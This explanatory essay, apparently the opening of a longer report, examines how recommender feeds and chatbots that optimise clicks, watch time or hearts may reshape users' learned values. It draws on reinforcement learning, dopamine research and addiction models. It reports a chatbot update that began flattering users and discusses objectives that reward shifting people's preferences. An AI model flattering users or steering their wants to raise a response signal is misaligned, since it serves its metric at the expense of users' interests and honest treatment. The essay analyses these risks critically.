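# How an AI system that optimizes human responses trains the person's own learned values

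## A person and an AI system that learn from each other

Many of the AI systems that people use every day change in response to how people react to them. A short-video app logs how long each viewer watches and uses this to select later videos. A company that runs a chatbot collects thumbs-up and heart reactions, then trains the next version to get more of them. People also learn from these systems. Someone who finds a certain kind of clip funny, or a certain kind of reply comforting, comes to expect that feeling and goes back for it, which in turn affects the responses that the system learns from.

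Researchers who study recommender systems (software that selects videos, products or posts for each user) call this coevolution. According to *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), people and technology have always changed one another, but they now do so faster because recommenders leave a lasting record of suggestions and choices, and companies can retrain them on that record with little or no human oversight.

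The *optimizer* is an AI system, or the training process behind it, that its makers adjust to raise some measure of human response. That measure is the *response signal*, which may be clicks, time spent, ratings or return visits. The *human learner* is the person whose values and habits shift with the rewards that the system delivers.

### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of mathematics that can describe both the person and the AI system. It studies how an agent learns, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The agent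 learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward over time.

Reward is immediate, while *value* looks ahead. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the value of a state is the amount of reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. In a common form,

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the value of the present state. A state can therefore have a high value while paying nothing now. Unlocking a phone is not much fun, but it leads to things that are.

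Reinforcement learning theory comes from computer science. Neuroscientists took it up when they found that it also models learning in mammalian brains. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reviews this history. The *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, drives the learning.

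When a person uses a video feed, two such learners face each other, and the action of one supplies the reward of the other.

| | Optimizer (a video feed) | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| State | The viewer's history and profile | What is on the screen, the hour, the viewer's mood |
| Action | Show a particular video | Watch, swipe on, close the app |
| Reward | The response signal, such as seconds watched | Amusement, relief, something useful |
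| What learning changes | The model's parameters | What the viewer expects from a type of video, or from opening the app |

The optimizer receives only a record of what the viewer does and has no access to the viewer's reward. Its designers assume that this behaviour shows what benefits the viewer.

### One pass through a video feed

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides the loop into three stages: the company collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model serves new recommendations, which affect what users do next. Suppose an app shows a viewer a sixty-second cooking clip and she watches fifty seconds of it.

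The first step is to collect responses, which requires deciding what counts as one. The production feed in *RECAP* (2026) registers an "effective view" when a video plays for more than seven seconds or to its end. If a video appears on the screen but falls short of this, the feed counts that against it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, describes a finer measure. It compares the viewer's fifty seconds on a clip with her past watch times for videos of similar length. If she watched 90 out of 100 earlier clips for no longer than this one, the clip scores 0.9.

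Kuaishou then trains the model, counting the top quarter of scores in each batch as successes (+1) and an explicit "dislike" as a failure (−1), and dropping everything else. This makes the model more likely to recommend videos like the successes to viewers with similar histories. A clip that bored the viewer has no effect on training unless she pressed "dislike".

The viewer also learns from the clip. She enjoyed it, so she expects slightly more from cooking videos and from the app. Next time she stops scrolling sooner when she sees a cooking video and watches it longer, which raises the video's score and makes the feed more likely to show her another.

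Kuaishou's tests give some idea of what happens when a system trains on responses to its own output. The team trained one version of a new model only on reactions to an older system's recommendations, and another on essentially the same number of samples, including some reactions to the new model's recommendations. Time in the app rose by 0.165% with the first version and 0.227% with the second. Comments fell by about 5% with the first and rose by about 6% with the second. These are changes in behaviour across a platform with 400 million daily users, and they do not show whether anyone's tastes changed.

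The input to such a feed changes before its parameters do. The recommender uses the viewer's history each time it selects a video, so a clip she has just finished can affect what comes next without any change to the parameters. When servers select the videos, feedback takes tens of seconds to several minutes to have an effect, according to *Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (2022), partly because the app fetches a whole page of videos at once. Ranking on the phone itself can respond before the viewer reaches the end of that page.

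*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that updates the live service's parameters for individual users and items every few minutes and the weights of the main network once a day. In a simulation on a public dataset of advertising clicks, updating the model every half hour instead of every five hours raised a standard accuracy score from 79.66 to 79.80, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The gain was tiny, but each shorter interval raised the score, and ByteDance updated as often as its computers allowed.

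*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports similar practices at YouTube, where part of the recommender trains continuously on data less than a day old. The recommender's *horizon*, or how far ahead the optimizer adds up its score, is 4 to 10 hours. The score fully counts the time a video keeps someone watching that evening, but it doesn't directly count any increase in how much she wants to use the app next month.

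ByteDance's engineers justify this speed on the grounds that a user's interests may change from one minute to the next. They treat the change as a property of the data that the model has to keep up with. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* describes recommendations themselves as another source of change in people's interests. A model built to track these changes cannot distinguish the ones it caused from the rest.

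### One pass through a chatbot

Chatbots learn more slowly, and from all their users together. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. If a user thanks the chatbot, scolds it or presses thumbs-down, the model will still be the same the next day.

The AI system learns from people when its maker trains the next version. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot. Users can leave a heart on a reply, and they do so for roughly one message in a thousand. Meta's team used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to train a separate *reward model* that estimates the chance that a reply will receive a heart. Training then used these estimates in place of users' reactions. For each prompt, the language model wrote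 four candidate replies, and the training process adjusted its weights to make the best-scoring one more likely. The same run also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. A round of training took one to two days on 256 processors. In a live test, the version trained with the most emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.

Meta chose hearts, which appear to rate single replies, partly because they predicted return visits. In its data, people whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

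The person and the model learn on different timescales. A lonely user who gets a warm answer feels better, learns to expect that, and perhaps opens the chatbot sooner the next time she is upset. If she leaves a heart, it is pooled with everyone else's and barely changes the model. The updated version she eventually uses is fitted to the few people who leave reactions.

People's responses to an AI system can change it within months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, in about a year. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Users' responses also influence which versions are released, because OpenAI tests candidates on a small group of users and considers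 their reactions when it decides. Even a model trained without thumbs ratings would therefore have been selected partly for users' approval.

This slow pace is not technically necessary. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding assistant into reward signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for a smaller model that completes code as the programmer types. Coding suits the method because users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour.

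A chatbot can also adapt to one person with no change to its weights. It uses what the user has written so far in a conversation, and it can draw on memory from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews a user's past chats and writes up what it finds as context for later ones. The company introduced this process in 2025 and rebuilt it in 2026. Such memory gives the model facts about the person but doesn't train it towards a response signal. If earlier training favoured replies that people reward with hearts, though, those facts would help the model produce the reply that this person would reward.

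The person often learns faster than the AI system. She learns from each clip or reply, and she may have thousands of exchanges with a chatbot before its weights change. She can still learn a great deal from a fixed policy in that time.

### Three meanings of "value"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word *value*, which has at least three meanings. Consider again the viewer who is still scrolling at one in the morning and has work at eight.

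Her *learned value*, in the reinforcement learning sense, is the reward her brain has come to expect from the next swipe, based on past rewards. She may be unable to put this expectation into words.

Her *revealed preference* is the preference we infer from her choice. She could have put the phone down and did not, so by this standard she prefers the feed to sleep.

Her *endorsed values* are those that she stands by on reflection. Over breakfast she may say, quite sincerely, that she would rather have slept.

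Companies mostly work with revealed preference because their logs record choices. The Kuaishou team writes that user feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". Han and colleagues are more careful. They call the hearts practical proxies for true satisfaction, which they explicitly do not claim to optimize.

There is a decent case for inferring people's preferences from their choices, but it assumes that the system doesn't change those preferences. People give something up when they choose, whereas a survey answer requires no sacrifice and tends to flatter the person who gives it. A company that overrode its users' choices in favour of what it supposed they would endorse would also be presuming a lot. The assumption fails if a feed causes a *preference shift*, a change in what someone prefers that results from the system's behaviour. Watch time alone can't show whether a feed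 made a viewer crave cooking videos or detected that she had always loved them, so if watching more counts as preferring more, both feeds score equally well.

Endorsed values are also an imperfect standard. People disagree with themselves from one day to the next, and someone who has discussed her life with a chatbot for a year may have gotten some of her considered opinions from it. Learned value also doesn't fully determine how strongly a reward attracts her, because how much she *wants* it can differ from how much she *likes* it.

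### Why addiction research is relevant

Addiction is the best-studied case of learned value going wrong. People with an addiction often know they would rather stop but continue anyway. Researchers in computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models to relate brain activity to behaviour, try to work out which step in the learning produces this. Liebenow and colleagues count addiction among the disorders where reinforcement learning has helped with this work.

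These models describe ordinary learning under unusual inputs, so applying them to users of feeds and chatbots does not assume that those users are addicted. Most people exposed to such inputs never develop a disorder. Gambling is the obvious comparison because it involves no drug. Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonhuman gamblers*, note that betting is recreation for most people but a serious disorder for some, an estimated 0.2% to 5.3% of adults in Western societies.

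Paglieri and colleagues also review experiments in which healthy rats chose between a small, certain portion of food and a larger one that often failed to arrive. A portion five times the size is worth the gamble only if it arrives at least one time in five. Rats were attracted to the uncertain option even when it gave them less food overall. One explanation they offer is that a light, which flashed whether or not the food came, may have become rewarding in itself and kept the rats choosing that option.

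The comparison with drugs and gambling is limited in two ways. Drugs act on the brain chemically, whereas a video or a message reaches it through the senses, so some parts of the drug models may not carry over. A roulette wheel also keeps the same odds after every spin, whoever is playing, while an optimizer adjusts to the player. A model of addiction with a fixed source of reward therefore needs to be extended to cover an optimizer.

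The loop raises three separate questions. The first is whether it can change what people want, rather than just discover it. The second is whether changing what people want helps the system meet its objective. That depends on the objective. Some objectives contain an *influence incentive*, meaning that every optimal policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with the system doing nothing. The third is whether anyone has observed such changes in what people want, in the laboratory or in products that people use. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. A feed could shift someone's tastes by accident even if that doesn't help it meet its objective, and an objective could reward influence that no system has yet learned to exert.

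## How reward prediction errors build learned values, and how drugs distort them

A person's learned values change when rewards turn out better or worse than she expected. The standard account of this is *temporal-difference learning*, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Addiction researchers have added a term to it for the effect of a drug.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

A learner that had to wait for every reward that counts towards a state's value would never get to update anything. But everything after the next reward is just the value of the next state, discounted once:

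$$V(\text{now}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\,(r_2 + \gamma r_3 + \dots)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(\text{next})\right]$$

A correct estimate therefore equals, on average, the reward that arrives plus the discounted value of the state the learner ends up in. The reward prediction error, usually written δ (delta), thus counts the next state's value along with the reward:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

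The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the *learning rate*:

$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\delta$$

Suppose a viewer gets a reward of 1 from each clip by a certain comedian, no further reward follows, and α is 0.2. Before the first clip she expects nothing, so δ is 1 and the value of the clips rises to 0.2. The second clip surprises her less, so δ is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. The third clip raises it to 0.488. As the value approaches 1, δ approaches zero and learning gradually stops. If the comedian then gets worse, δ turns negative and the value falls.

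Suppose a notification always comes one step before the clip, and γ is 0.9. The first time, she doesn't yet value the clip, so the notification's value stays at zero. The second time, the clip has a value of 0.2, which gives the notification an error of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a value of 0.036. With repetition, the notification's value climbs to 0.9, although the notification itself brings no reward. By then she expects the clip, so the surprise comes when the notification arrives and raises her expectation from very little to 0.9.

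δ does not measure pleasure. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, you become more willing to use the machine, and if you get none, you become less willing. If you get the one soda you paid for, you enjoy it as usual but learn nothing.

### Dopamine as the error signal

Temporal-difference learning became a theory of the brain because of recordings that Wolfram Schultz and his team made in monkeys, beginning around 1990. They measured the activity of dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release dopamine, while the monkeys received rewards such as fruit juice. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the signal appeared and no juice followed, the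 cells briefly stopped firing. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as δ.

A stricter test uses an effect called *blocking*. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. An experimenter then adds a tone, presenting it with the light before the same food. When the tone later sounds alone, the animal shows little sign of expecting food, even if the tone has preceded food many times. The light already predicted the food, so there was no error from which to learn about the tone. If learning depended only on how often two things occur together, the animal should have learned about the tone as it did about the light.

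In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), Schultz reports that dopamine neurons did not respond when no reward followed a blocked cue, because the animal had not learned to expect one. When a reward did follow the cue, the neurons fired in a burst.

Recordings show only that dopamine activity correlates with prediction error. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment that tested whether dopamine causes learning. Researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons during a blocking procedure, and this artificial burst of dopamine made the animals learn about the second cue, which they would not normally have done. Redish supposes that drugs have roughly this effect.

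### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Several groups now doubt that dopamine carries δ. The most developed alternative is a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In temporal-difference learning, an animal stores what tends to follow a cue, whereas in ANCCR it stores what tends to come before a reward and works out the forward prediction from that. For example, if a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward link is 100% and the forward link is 10%. In this model, dopamine triggers the search for what came before when something worth explaining has happened.

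In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues taught mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice with one minute between a reward and the next tone needed about 94 pairings before they began to lick in anticipation, while mice with ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many pairings in the ten-minute group. Ordinary temporal-difference models treat the learning rate, α, as a free parameter, so they could fit this result by letting α grow with the gap between rewards, but they don't explain why it should.

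If the same rule held for people using a feed, a viewer would learn no more from ten good clips in an evening than from one. But the shortest gap Burke and colleagues tested was thirty seconds, and a feed can deliver several clips in that time.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) examines how animals unlearn. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. For some mice, the researchers then played only tone A, without sugar, until the mice stopped licking. For others, they mixed these unrewarded trials with rewarded trials of tone B. When sugar returned after tone A, the mice that had heard tone A alone relearned the connection within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. The mice given mixed trials relearned it as slowly as if they had never known it, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this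 because each reward that arrives without tone A weakens the memory that rewards come after tone A.

Defenders of prediction errors explain the basic finding that old memories survive by proposing that the animal infers it is in a new situation and starts a separate memory for it, which leaves the old one untouched. Jeong and colleagues tested this by keeping the two kinds of session apart. Mice first stopped responding to tone A, and days later they got rewards after tone B. According to the explanation, the old memory should have been safe by then, but it still disappeared. In a further experiment, the old memory survived when the researchers suppressed dopamine during the tone B rewards. A 2007 model by Redish and colleagues, which includes inferred situations, reproduced the original difference between the groups but not this effect of dopamine.

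Both studies come from the laboratory that developed ANCCR. Among other critics, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about the timing of a reward. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) reject only the simplest interpretation, in which a burst of dopamine updates a value that includes no representation of what comes next. The debate remains unsettled. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, published in October 2026, still treats ANCCR as a rival to prediction-error models.

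The outcome matters more for models of addiction that treat drug-induced dopamine as a prediction error than for the claim that surprise drives learning, which blocking experiments support whatever dopamine does. If dopamine instead prompts the brain to look for what caused a reward, a drug should leave an unusually strong memory of whatever preceded it, but the drug's value would not necessarily keep rising.

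### An error that expectation cannot cancel

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine through their chemistry. Cocaine does so directly, nicotine and heroin indirectly. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish asked what would happen to a temporal-difference learner if part of its error signal came from a drug. An ordinary reward stops producing an error once the learner expects it. The drug's contribution, which he called D, arrives however well the learner expects it. In the notation used here, his rule is

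$$\delta = \max\{\,r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}) + D,\; D\,\}$$

The learner takes whichever of the two quantities is larger, so δ never falls below D.

Suppose α = 0.2, D = 0.5, and the drug gives the same ordinary reward of 1 as the comedian's clips. On first use, δ is 1.5 and the drug's value rises to 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the clip. The drug's value grows quickly over the first five uses because the ordinary reward is still partly unexpected. After that, the learner fully expects the reward, and a normal error would be zero or negative. The rule instead keeps δ at 0.5, so each further use adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the drug's value.

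| Number of uses | Value of the clip | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 5.51 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.51 |

The floor matters more than the size of D. Without it, the drug would act like a larger reward. The error δ would be 1 + 0.5 − V, so the drug's learned value would settle at 1.5, matching what the drug delivers, and learning would stop. With the floor, even a tiny D eventually raises the drug's value above that of any fixed reward. In his simulations, Redish set D at 0.025, against an ordinary reward of 1. The simulated user first took the drug because it was rewarding, and D slowly made the drug-taking harder to dislodge.

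The simulations reproduced some known features of addiction. As the price rose, demand for the drug fell, but only about half as steeply as demand for a natural reward. Simulated users could still choose a large enough alternative reward over the drug, which fits the partial success of treatments that give people vouchers for staying off drugs. The model also implies that vouchers work best early on, before the drug's value has grown.

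Redish contrasts this with the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh the drawbacks of quitting against its distant benefits and choose to carry on. If that theory is right, an addict's choices still reflect what she prefers overall, whereas in Redish's model they reflect a learned value that no longer matches the reward it was supposed to estimate. An optimizer that learned from those choices could not distinguish the two cases.

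Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated drug exposure. He also ran a version of the model in which each use made dopamine 1% less effective. Behaviour looked much the same, but all values stayed finite. With the numbers in the table, D alone could add no more than about 10 in total in that version.

### Tests in rats

In Redish's model, a drug always produces an error, so an animal should keep attaching value to new cues even when an older cue already predicts the drug. In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking. The rats learned little about the added cue, as they would have with food.

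Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared away and quietens the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then measured the share of each rat's lever presses on the lever that switched on the second cue, where 0.5 means no preference. With food, the share was 0.69 for rats that had no earlier predictor and 0.59 for rats that did, which is blocking. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57.

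Jaffe and colleagues interpret this as an absence of blocking, but neither nicotine group pressed reliably more than chance. The rats may have learned too little about the cue to show whether an earlier cue would have blocked the learning. The quarter of the rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue pressed for the second cue at 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the lowest quarter, and food-trained rats showed no such split. But the top quarter was only seven animals. In 2021, Redish described the result as "exactly as predicted" by his model and said that most of the other rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, but Jaffe's numbers are less clear-cut than that.

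The model also implies that any further use makes a drug more valuable, even at a lower dose. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that delivered equal amounts of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, but the results did not fit this prediction. Redish suggests that most animals are keeping the drug in their bodies at a preferred level, and that his model describes the minority that lose control. Independent evidence supports the existence of such a minority. For example, when rats can choose between cocaine and a sweet drink, most take the drink, but a small group reliably takes cocaine. However, a model that describes only a minority is hard to refute with results from whole groups.

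One prediction has been partly confirmed. If a drug keeps producing δ after an animal has learned to expect the drug, dopamine should rise twice in trained animals, at the cue and again at the drug. Researchers have since found both rises in rats given cocaine, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives much of this dopamine.

Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested a central prediction of the theory. If prediction errors from a drug keep raising its value, dopamine neurons should respond far more to a cue for the drug than to a cue for anything else. Rats learned that one tone meant sugar water, another meant a dose of the fast-acting opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. The researchers compared how the same 21 neurons responded to each tone and found no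 difference between the drug tone and the sugar tone, although the rats would work harder for remifentanil than for sugar. They also found no difference in a second experiment, which compared plain water with water plus remifentanil.

In rats with a history of opioids, however, the neurons reacted more strongly than in other rats to the sugar tone, and even to the tone that predicted nothing. This looks like a change in how strongly the animal responds to cues in general, since runaway learning about one drug doesn't produce this pattern. It is closer to the theory of incentive sensitization, in which wanting can grow without a matching change in learned value.

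By contrast, an abstract in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* reports that people with cocaine addiction had weaker brain signals of prediction error than other people, mainly because their brains responded less to the reward they received.

Together, these results are evidence against D setting a permanent minimum for the error signal in every user, though it may do so in some animals and for some drugs. As a formal matter, a learner whose error signal cannot reach zero will still overvalue whatever keeps the error up.

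### When habit and judgement disagree

In Redish's model, a user has one value for the drug and acts on it, so the model cannot describe an addict who would rather stop but keeps using it. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, try to explain this conflict by giving the learner several values for the same behaviour.

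In this model, people represent an action at several levels of detail. "Make tea" is an abstract plan, below it are steps such as boiling the water and finding a cup, and at the bottom are the movements of the hand. Each level has its own estimate of what the behaviour is worth. The abstract level learns quickly because it has only one step to evaluate, and each level below uses the estimate from the level above as its target, which speeds up learning of the details. The model relies on dopamine connections that run from the ventral striatum, associated here with abstract evaluation, to the dorsal striatum, associated with habits.

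With an ordinary reward every level ends up at the same value. A drug adds D each time the signal passes down a level, so in the long run

$$V_{\text{lower}} = V_{\text{upper}} + D$$

The bias is small at each level but accumulates down the hierarchy. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012), an earlier summary of the model, uses a reward of 10, a D of 2 and, after 150 trials, a punishment of 16. The reward and punishment sum to −6. If the top level of a five-level hierarchy values the drug at −6, the levels below it settle at −4, −2, 0 and +2. The person correctly judges that the drug does more harm than good, but her lowest-level habits still favour it.

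Which level controls behaviour depends on practice. Early on, the abstract level is the most reliable because the detailed levels have learned little. With long experience, the detailed levels' estimates become more certain and start to control behaviour instead. Early punishment therefore works, because the abstract level still controls behaviour and learns that the drug is bad before a habit forms. After months of use, the same punishment still convinces the person that the drug is bad, but she keeps taking it. Similarly, rats ignore punishment only after prolonged access to cocaine.

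This version also allows blocking, because each level's value stops rising once it is D above its neighbour. The bias behaves like the extra reward in the example without Redish's floor, so the values don't grow without limit. Keramati and Gutkin add that blocking should be complete only after long initial training. After moderate training, the abstract level would have nothing left to learn about a new cue, but the habit levels would still be learning.

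Willuhn and colleagues found some evidence for the order of events by measuring dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues for the drug released dopamine in the ventral striatum almost from the start, but in the dorsal striatum only much later. The later response disappeared if the ventral striatum on the same side was damaged. These results fit a signal passing down from the ventral striatum to the dorsal striatum, but they don't show that the lower levels overvalue the drug. A better test would be to punish well-trained rats for taking cocaine. If the lower levels do overvalue the drug, its cue should then push dopamine below its resting level in the ventral striatum while still raising it in the dorsal striatum.

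In this model, a viewer who is still scrolling at one in the morning resembles the addict because her habits and her judgement disagree. But with no D, the two eventually agree, and she stops scrolling after enough bad mornings. Until then her habits can lag behind her judgement, because the detailed levels learn slowly. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many times will keep pressing even after experimenters have made the food nauseating, and no drug is involved. A disagreement between habit and judgement is therefore weak evidence of anything like addiction unless it lasts.

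### What could replace D without a drug

The brain can learn to expect whatever pleasure a screen brings, so D appears to be zero for every app. If it is, the models above reduce to ordinary learning, which is a serious objection to applying them to apps.

Some gamblers become addicted anyway. In 2013, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual moved gambling disorder into the same category as drug addictions, the first behavioural addiction included there. In *Disordered gambling*, Clark (2014) asks how betting can become addictive.

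The gap between drugs and other rewards may be smaller than it seems. In rats, stimulants raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, while food raised it by 37%. But in recordings from single neurons that responded to both cocaine cues and sugar cues, the response to cocaine cues was only about 50% greater. Clark concludes that drugs differ from natural rewards more in degree than in kind, although a dopamine surge from outside the brain's own control may still matter. He then looks for other factors that could explain the difference.

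Uncertainty alone isn't enough to produce something like D. A gambler can never fully predict the next result and so keeps experiencing errors, but the positive errors from wins and the negative errors from losses can cancel out. If a bet pays 1 one time in five, for example, a temporal-difference learner settles on a value of about 0.2, which is correct. To get something like D, the learner has to give losses less weight.

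Gamblers may learn less from losses than from wins. Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a win raises the value of a bet, whereas a loss often leads the gambler to decide that the situation was different, because she chose the wrong machine or made a mistake she won't repeat. Gambling researchers call this hindsight bias. If α is 0.2 for wins and only 0.05 for losses, the bet's value settles around 0.5 instead of 0.2. If losses taught her nothing at all, it would climb to 1, the full value of a win, and she would approach every bet as though she were going to win it. Unlike Redish's D, this distortion can't raise the bet's value without limit, but it can still lead a gambler to lose a great deal of money.

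Early luck would make things worse. In one study that Clark cites, 26% of people with gambling disorder said they had won big the first time they gambled, winning $620 on average. They may have misremembered, and the figure doesn't show how many people who won big the first time never developed a problem.

Games of chance also contain outcomes that feel like progress. In a near miss, the reels of a slot machine stop one position short of a match. This is still a loss, and players find it more unpleasant than a clear miss, yet it makes them more eager to continue. That reaction makes sense in games of skill, where an archer who narrowly misses is improving. Clark and his colleagues found that the effect was absent in people with damage to the insula, a brain region involved in sensing the state of the body, but present in most people with damage elsewhere. The patients with insula damage also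 did not expect red to be "due" after a run of black in a roulette-style game. The near-miss effect and the belief that a color is due are both errors about chance, which people have less opportunity to make when watching a comedy clip than when playing a slot machine.

Clark extends the analysis to video games, which have gains, losses and unpredictable rewards but also involve real skill. As a player improves, winning should become more predictable and the prediction errors should shrink. Designers avoid this by making the game harder as the player progresses. An optimizer that chooses each clip based on a viewer's past responses might also keep prediction errors from shrinking, even if nobody designed it to.

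## How wanting can grow while liking does not

In Redish's model, a person pursues a reward as strongly as she has learned to value it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think this leaves out a step. In their account, the brain sets the pull of a reward when a person meets it or a cue for it, and the pull can change while her learned values and her pleasure stay the same. They call this pull *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting. Someone who wants a holiday in the ordinary sense has thought about it and expects to enjoy it. Incentive salience can draw her towards something she doesn't expect to enjoy, sometimes without her noticing. *Liking* is the pleasure she feels when a reward arrives.

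### Separating wanting from pleasure

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. If so, a rat without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. Berridge could test this because rats, apes and human babies make similar faces when they taste things, licking their lips or putting out their tongues for sweet tastes and gaping at bitter ones. An experimenter can put the liquid straight into a rat's mouth, so its face indicates whether it likes the taste even if it would never fetch the food.

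Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and striatum. Rats in this condition can walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them. Their facial reactions to sugar and bitter quinine were nonetheless normal. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste as other rats do, and the sedative diazepam increased their liking in the usual way.

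Berridge and Robinson concluded that rats need dopamine to want rewards, but not to like them or to learn new likes and dislikes. The claim about learning is weaker, because the rats may have learned to dislike a flavour without dopamine, and because artificial bursts of dopamine do make animals learn about cues in blocking experiments.

Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, describe the reverse experiment, in which Cindy Wyvell raised dopamine. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, learned that a cue meant free sugar. In the test, no sugar came, and the cue appeared for 30 seconds at a time while the rats kept pressing. They pressed harder whenever it was on. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens released dopamine there and made the cue's effect about four times as large. It didn't change how hard the rats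 worked between cues, and in another test it didn't increase their liking of real sugar. The drug was active throughout the session, so if it had simply made the rats expect better sugar, they should have pressed more the whole time.

Studies of people provide similar evidence. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users reported no feeling from the dose, and it had no measurable effect on their heart or circulation. They said both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In another study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they thought was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

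These users worked for something without feeling any benefit, but incentive salience may not be the reason. In Redish's model, a dose too small to feel could still raise dopamine and therefore the drug's learned value, so users would press the same button.

Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, show the opposite pattern. Even when they are apathetic about rewards, they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do.

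*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes a competing view, that liking and wanting are normally two aspects of a single reward value. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting a fruit juice worth 1 to her. Her wanting is 0.5 beforehand, and her liking is 1 if she gets the juice. The two numbers differ only because she didn't know whether she would get it. Berridge and Aldridge agree that liking and wanting usually go together. The clearest cases in which one changes without the other involve drugs, brain damage or direct brain stimulation.

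Berridge and Aldridge describe these cases with terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Predicted utility* is how much a person expects to like an outcome, and *experienced utility* is how much she likes it when it comes. *Remembered utility* is how good she recalls it being. *Decision utility* is the value shown by what she chooses and pursues. If she buys a ticket for a film she expects to love and then hates it, her choice was mistaken but rational. Berridge and Aldridge call a choice irrational only when decision utility differs from predicted utility, for example when she pursues something more strongly than her expectations justify. Incentive salience is one component of decision utility, so a large enough burst of it would produce such a choice.

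### A gain on learned value

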